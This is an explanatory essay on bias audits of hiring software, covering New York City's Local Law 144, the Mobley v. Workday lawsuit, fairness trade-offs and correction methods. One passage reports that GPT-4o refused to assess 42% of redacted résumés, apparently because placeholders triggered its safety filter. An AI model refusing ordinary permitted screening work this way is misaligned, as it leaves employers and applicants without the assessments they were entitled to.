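US employment law already had a concept that suits hiring software, called disparate impact. A practice that looks neutral but disproportionately screens out one group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant making this claim needs evidence of how a tool treats different groups, but employers and vendors hold most of that evidence. Laws that require audits are meant to make it public.

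### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

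The law covers software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, even if the score often determines who gets an interview.

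The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that scans a bank of résumés or contacts potential candidates. Facebook's delivery of job adverts and LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters both seem to fall outside the law, although researchers have found gender gaps in each.

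| | What the city requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these | Age and disability, and any group that makes up less than 2% of the data |
| Data | Records of real applicants, or test data if there are too few | The period covered, and how to create test data |
| Measure | Selection rates and impact ratios | Statistical significance |
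| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | Where the audit's full details go |
| Response to a bad result | Nothing | Whether to change the tool or stop using it |

The last row surprises people who assume that a tool has to pass. The city sets no minimum impact ratio, though DCWP reminds employers that other laws against discrimination still apply. (An employer who finds a gap can't simply add points for one group, because US law restricts adjusting scores that way.)

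The summary must give the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications it will assess.

When a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

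The city's worked example illustrates the lack of a significance test. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, just below the four-fifths threshold. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

### Few audits, and many gaps in them

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because it could mean a violation, a tool outside the law's definition, or no tool. Outsiders can't tell which, since each employer decides for itself whether its software counts, and they can't see how much weight recruiters give a score.

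Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Many of these systems don't score applicants, so the gap overstates non-compliance, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

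More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. I would not read the 53% as the share of biased tools, because an audit can include more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, and chance alone will push some below 0.8. Employers with bad results may also have been less willing to publish, which would make the published audits look better than the rest.

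Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and DCWP doesn't let auditors infer it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every unknown applicant belonged to it:

lowest rate = number selected ÷ (applicants + unknowns)

highest rate = (number selected + unknowns) ÷ (applicants + unknowns)

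In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% (170/640) to 66% (420/640), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Since the rate for white applicants was 52%, the impact ratio would be between 0.51 and 1.27.

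On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had more basic faults. One used scores from a random number generator, which will give every group nearly the same results whatever the real tool does. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the city's definition compares each group with the most selected group. Several employers posted what seemed to be the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue. The law lets employers share an audit based on pooled data, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can also hide gaps in individual jobs.

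### Enforcement by complaint

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

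An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost more than $500,000. But fines deter employers only if they expect to be fined, and the department relied mostly on complaints to find violations. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know is being used, and an employer who ignores the law won't have told them about it. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

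DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to act mainly on complaints, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

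### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software relies instead on ordinary discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that he was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which draws on Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the plaintiffs say that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce their biases. They also say that the name of Mobley's historically Black college, Morehouse, on his résumé could have acted as a proxy for race.

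Workday denies all this. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asks for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. If true, that would rule out one kind of bias, but the tools could still have a disparate impact through proxies for those traits.

Workday also says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Employment law mainly binds employers, but it can also bind their agents, and the plaintiffs argue that a software vendor becomes an employer's agent when the employer lets the software reject applicants. Judge Rita Lin let this theory go forward. Her ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision-making the plaintiffs attributed to Workday's software, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She allowed the disparate-impact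 claims but rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate. Local Law 144, by contrast, makes only the employer or employment agency responsible for the audit.

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a group claim for age discrimination. This let other applicants hear about the case and choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. The certification did not establish that their claims were true. Local Law 144 would have been little help to these applicants, because its audits don't have to cover age.

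In June 2026 the court ruled on another Workday motion to dismiss claims. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that California law can apply to what Workday does in California even when the applicants live and apply for jobs elsewhere. The court also let the plaintiffs add allegations about proxies to their disability claim. It struck out two theories, a new one based on race and one that treated Workday as a direct employer, because both went beyond the changes to the complaint it had permitted.

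The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group of people who had joined the age claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings. Workday says the disputed features came from two companies and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues that, for most people in the age claim, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.

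Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair criticism of using the applicants' accounts as evidence, since most applications fail with or without AI. But showing that the software had no effect would require comparing the selection rates of similar applicants with and without it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained, and gave no opinion on causation.

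Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### When a bias test is secret

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protects the results. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their legal work. The law firm Houston Harbaugh notes that the ruling also covers the data and the code, though Workday had to hand over reports it had filed with federal agencies about its own workforce.

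Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. She found that Workday did not control the data because its contracts give customers ownership of it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Accounts differ on what the plaintiffs did receive. PYMNTS, summarising an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits.

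One reasonable argument for secrecy is that if a company's own tests could be used against it in court, its lawyers might advise it not to test at all, and it would never find problems it could have fixed. But secrecy also lets a company learn that a tool is biased and keep selling it, while outsiders can't distinguish it from a company whose tests went well. A company that relies on its tests as a defence generally has to disclose them despite privilege, but it chooses whether to use that defence, and will presumably disclose good results more readily than bad ones.

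### Rules elsewhere

Colorado has retreated the furthest. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Technology companies objected to the cost and warned that some firms would stop doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a law replacing it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

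Colorado's narrowed law mostly gives people a right to information. Companies must tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, including decisions about jobs. People who get an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Correcting errors would do little for an applicant whom a biased model scores low using accurate data. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of such tools are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it.

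Illinois and California have instead applied their existing discrimination laws to software. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's Civil Rights Council rules, in force since October 2025, clarify that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The rules don't require an audit, but whether an employer tested for bias can count for or against it in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test and to disclose good results.

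At the federal level, by contrast, Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Applicants can still bring their own cases, as Mobley has, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But rejected applicants don't have a federal agency's power to investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone has proved anything.

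The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. It requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also widen the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias. That could help with the missing data on race that undermined many of New York's audits, since auditors need to know applicants' race to compare racial groups.

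### Should audits be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that outsiders learn little without them. The study of pymetrics was possible only because the company agreed to cooperate, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case have spent more than three years seeking evidence. Despite its faults, Local Law 144 made public some figures that Gerchick and colleagues could collect and criticise. They argue that better rules would fix many of the faults. Employers could submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format, keep old audits available, and test for bias against more groups.

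Opponents object to the cost of the required audits. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor and, where possible, records of real applicants, every year for every tool, whereas a name-swap test of a language model is cheap. The expense is hardest on small employers, who have the least data and so would learn the least from an audit of their own. Employers can lower the cost by sharing an audit, but a shared audit reveals less about each of them.

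I worry more that the audits give false reassurance. News reports in 2023 said the law would make companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but it has never required that. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version of the audit didn't say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools "pass" verdicts when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that even a sound audit can miss bias, because the law requires an audit of a single tool and not of the rest of the hiring process.

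Ordinary applicants may get little from the audits. Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied the law together, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them. Regulators, researchers and lawyers are more likely to read them. This gives employers a reason not to publish, because a low impact ratio gives a plaintiff evidence, while deciding that the law doesn't apply has so far carried little risk.

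New York's experience is therefore good evidence against a law that lets employers decide whether it covers them and relies on complaints for enforcement. It is much weaker evidence against audits in general, because no one has yet tried the stricter version that Gerchick and colleagues propose. Neither their study nor the one by Wright and colleagues measured whether publishing impact ratios changes who gets hired, so that question remains open. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, but its title doesn't mention the applicants the tools reject.

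## Which value judgements does an audit bring to light?

New York's law makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no minimum, so readers have to decide what a low ratio means. Their answer depends on whom they think the system should select. A recruiter can turn down a résumé without ever defining a good candidate. In a 2019 talk, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan said that if you asked hiring managers what they were trying to maximise, they might not know. Developers of screening software have to write down what it should maximise, because they need a recorded outcome for it to predict, and someone also has to set the passing score.

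### What the system looks for

The talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (Mullainathan, 2019) uses Amazon's recruiting tool as an example. Going by press reports, Mullainathan thinks the tool predicted which résumés had led to interviews rather than which applicants would do good work. He compares this with automating a baseball umpire. An engineer could program the strike zone as the rules define it, or train a model on umpires' past calls and reproduce their mistakes. Hiring is harder because no rule book defines a good employee, so someone has to choose a definition.

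Pymetrics chose applicants' resemblance to a company's current staff as its target. This avoids copying recruiters' decisions directly, but relies on the assumption that the company already employs the right sort of people. A firm that wanted a different workforce would need a different target.

GPT-4o-mini favoured papers from Harvard and Stanford without being instructed to, which leaves editors to decide whether a university's name should count in publishing. Journals that hide authors' names from reviewers have already decided that it shouldn't, at least for the review stage.

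Feeds are mostly designed to maximize engagement, which means counting a click as approval of the post. LinkedIn's fairness standard concerns only the accuracy of predictions, so meeting it doesn't settle whether engagement was the right thing to predict.

Mullainathan's point about written targets applies best to models trained for one task. A general-purpose language model has no target for "good applicant" that an auditor could look up. Part of the standard comes from the employer's prompt and more from the developer's post-training, and the auditor has to infer the rest from the model's answers.

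### A health programme that predicted cost

The clearest case of a badly chosen target comes from healthcare. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm. They had its inputs, scores and target, as well as health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

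The software gave each patient a risk score without using race, and the health system automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be identified.

The bias came from the software's target, which was how much a patient would cost in the following year. The software predicted this about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

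To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

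| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the Black share nearly doubles from the first to the last. Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

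An audit of selection rates would have suggested bias against the wrong group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the software selected them more often than white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is about 0.63, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so an auditor using that rule would have investigated bias against them.

It is less clear whether choosing cost as the target was simply a mistake. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. By their measure, this cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, takes the company's response as a sign that it had misunderstood the consequences of its choice. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues,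 2020) suggests instead that cost was the right target for hospitals and insurers but the wrong one for society. The company's cooperation doesn't settle this, since a firm that expects bad publicity has reasons to cooperate either way. Predicting cost is defensible if the programme exists to save money but not if it exists to help the sickest patients, and no data about patients can establish which purpose is right.

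### Where to draw the line

Even with an agreed target, someone has to choose a cutoff. Mullainathan's example is a study of bail in New York, where judges released 74% of defendants and the crime rate among those released was 11.3%. If the courts had ranked defendants by predicted risk, they could have released the same share with about a quarter less crime, or kept the same crime rate and jailed about 40% fewer people. Both options use the same predictions, and choosing between the two means weighing the freedom of people awaiting trial against the harm that some of them will do.

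In hiring, the corresponding choice is between rejecting good applicants and passing weak ones. Suppose that a score q is the probability that an applicant is qualified, and that rejecting a qualified applicant is k times as bad as passing an unqualified one. Passing the applicant is then the better choice when:

q × k > 1 − q, or equivalently q > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is as bad as wrongly advancing an unqualified one, the cutoff for advancing an applicant is a 50% chance of being qualified. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad, the cutoff falls to 20%. An employer with plenty of applicants loses little by missing a good one, while the applicant may lose a job, so the relative weight of the two errors depends on whose losses count.

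Estimates of k can vary widely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates from criminal justice that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. By the same formula, a court would apply the label at a 28% chance of reoffending if k were 2.6, and at about 6% if k were 15.

### Why fairness measures conflict

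Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accurately reported that among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also accurately, that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants given that label went on to reoffend.

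In an invented hiring example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women count as qualified. The screener passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of the rest, whatever their gender.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

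The error rates are equal, so a qualified woman has the same chance of passing as a qualified man. But the impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Women who pass are also less likely to be qualified than men who pass, and an employer who noticed this would have a reason to trust women's passes less.

Fixing one of these problems makes another worse. Chouldechova derives an equation that links them:

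false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified and v is the share of those passed who are qualified. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who pass, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified people who fail. For a woman's pass to be as reliable as a man's, v must be 0.8. If the screener still passes 80% of qualified women, then:

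false positive rate = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 ≈ 0.086

The screener would have to pass only 6 of the 70 unqualified women, or 8.6%, while passing 20% of unqualified men. Women's selection rate would drop to 30% and the impact ratio to 0.60. If the screener instead equalized selection rates by passing 50 women, including the same 24 qualified ones, it would pass 37% of unqualified women, and fewer than half of the women who passed would be qualified.

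Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people.

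A little algebra shows the conflict. Let a be the average score of qualified people and b the average score of unqualified people. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of a whole group equals p, the share of it that is qualified, so:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a)

If a and b are the same for men and women, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1, b is 0 and the right-hand side is undefined. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one measure had to differ between the two groups.

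The proof doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores, so a panel of human recruiters faces the same conflict. The conflict shrinks as the groups become more alike. If 48 of the 100 women in the example were qualified instead of 30, the impact ratio would be 0.98 and 79% of the women who passed would be qualified, close to the figure for men. An auditor who finds a large gap therefore needs to know how much the groups differ on the target before citing the theorem to dismiss it.

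### Who counts as qualified?

The example assumed that 50 men and 30 women were qualified, but in practice someone has to define "qualified". Suppose the employer uses managers' ratings, and 50 women are as good as the 50 qualified men, but the managers underrate 20 of them and count only 30 as qualified. The screener passes 24 of those 30 and 4 of the other 20, so it passes 28 of the 50 good women, or 56%, compared with 80% of the good men. An auditor who relied on the managers' ratings would still report equal error rates.

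Chouldechova acknowledges the same weakness in the COMPAS data, which record only the offences that the authorities detect. In FBI figures the paper cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every measure that uses recorded reoffending could mislead. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give an example from lending. Among people who would repay a loan, a bank can treat disabled and non-disabled applicants equally, but discrimination by employers may have left fewer disabled people able to repay.

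An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who is qualified, so the rates can't show whether a gap between groups is justified. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Does accepting a risk of error require values?

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before machine learning. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the claim that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. That decision is partly ethical, because the strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

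In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument to software and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could build an algorithm free of values. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* summarises one of Johnson's examples. A program that detects people can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on office lights than if it steers a car, so an engineer can't decide how accurate it needs to be without considering the harm its mistakes could do.

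The main objection is that scientists can just report probabilities and let others act on them. A software vendor could likewise supply scores and let the employer choose the cutoff. Workday takes a similar position when it says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires a judgement about when the evidence is good enough.

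That reply has not convinced everyone. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes how a planner can choose a policy without accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the rest. This partly weakens Rudner's premise that someone has to accept a hypothesis, but the planner still has to make value judgements about how good or bad each outcome would be.

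A formal result in economics partly supports the objection. Rambachan and colleagues describe models in which a planner who cares about equality should change only the rule for selecting people and leave the predictions alone. The planner's values then affect only the cutoff, and the prediction can be as accurate as possible. But the result assumes that everyone knows which outcome to predict, and they accept that many screening decisions lack a precise definition of it. With the health software, for example, a hospital could have moved the cutoff anywhere and would still have been ranking patients by cost.

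The objection therefore works better for the threshold than for the target. Even for the threshold, it works only if the vendor really leaves the choice to recruiters, and Pymetrics made that choice for them with its "do not recommend" label.

Johnson considers a narrower defence, that the step that updates probabilities on fixed evidence could be free of values. She allows that this might be possible, but argues that software restricted to that step would have implausibly limited uses. Sterkenburg thinks some of Johnson's other arguments are too hasty, since engineers often have good, purely truth-related reasons to prefer a method. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values.

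### The auditor's own choices

Auditors accept risks of error too. A false alarm can damage a vendor whose software is fair, and a missed bias continues to harm applicants. The usual 5% significance level is one way to balance these errors, but Rudner quotes a remark in a 1951 statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about it. Correcting for multiple tests, as Bommasani and colleagues did, favours the vendor because it makes false alarms less likely and missed biases more likely.

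*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that testing how well models could predict people's life outcomes also took value judgements, even though the project that did so made no decisions about anyone, because two risks had to be weighed. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could lead governments to waste money on algorithms that don't work.

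The four-fifths line is another convention. The screener in the example fails with a ratio of 0.76, but would pass if regulators had chosen three quarters. Using a ratio is also a choice. Selection rates of 4% and 5% give a ratio of 0.8, and so do rates of 80% and 100%, although the gap is one place per 100 applicants in the first case and 20 in the second.

Auditors also decide which groups to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who identified as Black, including those who also identified with another race, with patients who identified only as white. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying combinations of racial and ethnic identities. New York City made a similar choice when it left age out of its required audits. Auditors also choose whether to pool positions, and that choice changed the verdict on pymetrics.

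The largest choice is between equal treatment and equal outcomes. A name-swap test takes applicants' qualifications as given, while judging an employer by its selection rates in effect makes it answerable for disadvantages that arose earlier. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that equalising selection rates can require treating otherwise similar people differently, which the law sometimes prohibits. Whether that different treatment seems reasonable depends on whether one believes that employers should help to undo past disadvantage or that they owe each applicant only an impartial reading.

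Rudner advised scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, because ignoring them does not make an inquiry more objective. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same. They noted that no algorithm can satisfy every measure of fairness, and explained that they had compared patients' health because the software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. Auditors of hiring software seldom have such a specific stated purpose to work from; "find the best candidates", for example, leaves open what the candidates should be best at.

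## Can the bias be corrected?

Developers and employers can shrink most of the gaps that audits measure, but some fixes fail outside the test and some help only part of the intended group. A fix can change the files a system receives, how it learns, or the cutoff it applies. Many employers instead leave the software unchanged and have a person check its recommendations.

### Hiding names and affiliations

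The simplest remedy is to delete the cue before the file reaches the system. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this on their Japanese résumés with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that replaces personal details with placeholders. It caught every name. In this part of the analysis, women scored about 0.14 points higher than men on the ten-point scale when names were visible, and the gap almost vanished when names were hidden.

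Hiding the name was almost bound to close the gap, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical without it. (The models still gave identical texts different scores 17% of the time, which is noise.) The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but real men's and women's résumés differ in many other ways. An earlier experiment showed that a classifier can usually tell them apart even without names, hobbies and gendered words.

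Redacting applications also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of them, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. An employer who checked only for bias could miss these refusals.

An applicant's college can be a proxy for race, and employers can't easily delete it because they may want to know where the applicant studied. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white and in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges.

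Hiding authors' names from a reviewing model can also fail because the model may already know the paper. GPT-4o-mini recognised six of the ten papers in the audit by Howell and colleagues because its training data included their titles and authors' names, from drafts and press coverage that appeared before the journal published them. The researchers disguised the papers by altering the titles and abstracts, which a journal could not routinely do to its authors' work.

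Hiding identities can help even when some clues to them remain. Human reviewers often guess who wrote a paper too, yet Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

### Changing the training or the cutoff

A developer who controls the model can correct it more directly. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai, 2021) compares several ways of doing so. The models in the study read 397,340 online biographies, without names or pronouns, and predicted which of 28 occupations each person had. An uncorrected model of this kind tends to classify men correctly more often than women in mostly male occupations.

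One way to correct the bias is to reweight the training data. Suppose the data contain biographies of 800 male surgeons and 200 female surgeons. Each woman's biography keeps a weight of 1, and each man's gets a weight of 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25, so both genders have a total weight of 200. Once the developer has done this for every occupation, gender alone doesn't help predict who is a surgeon in the weighted data.

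Other corrections add a constraint to the training. In one, the developer trains the model repeatedly and gives more weight to errors that widen the gender gap. In another, called adversarial training, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's gender from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the second is right. A third discourages any link between a person's first name and the accuracy of the prediction, so it needs no record of anyone's gender. This could help employers whose applicants often leave the gender question blank.

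The easiest correction leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff score. If the model correctly labels 80% of male surgeons but only 70% of female surgeons, the developer lowers the cutoff for women until the model correctly labels 80% of female surgeons too.

The table shows results for models that represented each biography as the average of its word embeddings. The gender gap is the typical difference, across occupations, between the shares of women and men whose occupation the model identified correctly. The last column is explained below.

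| Correction | Remaining gender gap | Accuracy | Link with gendered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data | 6.1 points | 94% | 0.77 |
| Separate model for each gender | 6.0 points | 94% | 0.82 |
| Costlier errors in training | 3.5 points | 88% | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training | 15 points | 97% | 0.55 |
| Separate cutoffs | 0 | 97% | 0.85 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they average 28 yes-or-no questions, such as "is this person a surgeon?", and a program that always answered no would score about 96% if tested on all the biographies. The researchers also tested BERT, a more capable language model, which had to pick one occupation out of 28. It was right 84% of the time with reweighted data and 85% with separate cutoffs or separate models, so the choice of correction made little difference to accuracy. The comparison omits an uncorrected model, so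 it doesn't show how much any of the corrections reduces accuracy.

Separate cutoffs closed the gap completely, but US employers may not use them. Under a 1991 ban in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), an employer selecting applicants may not adjust employment test scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

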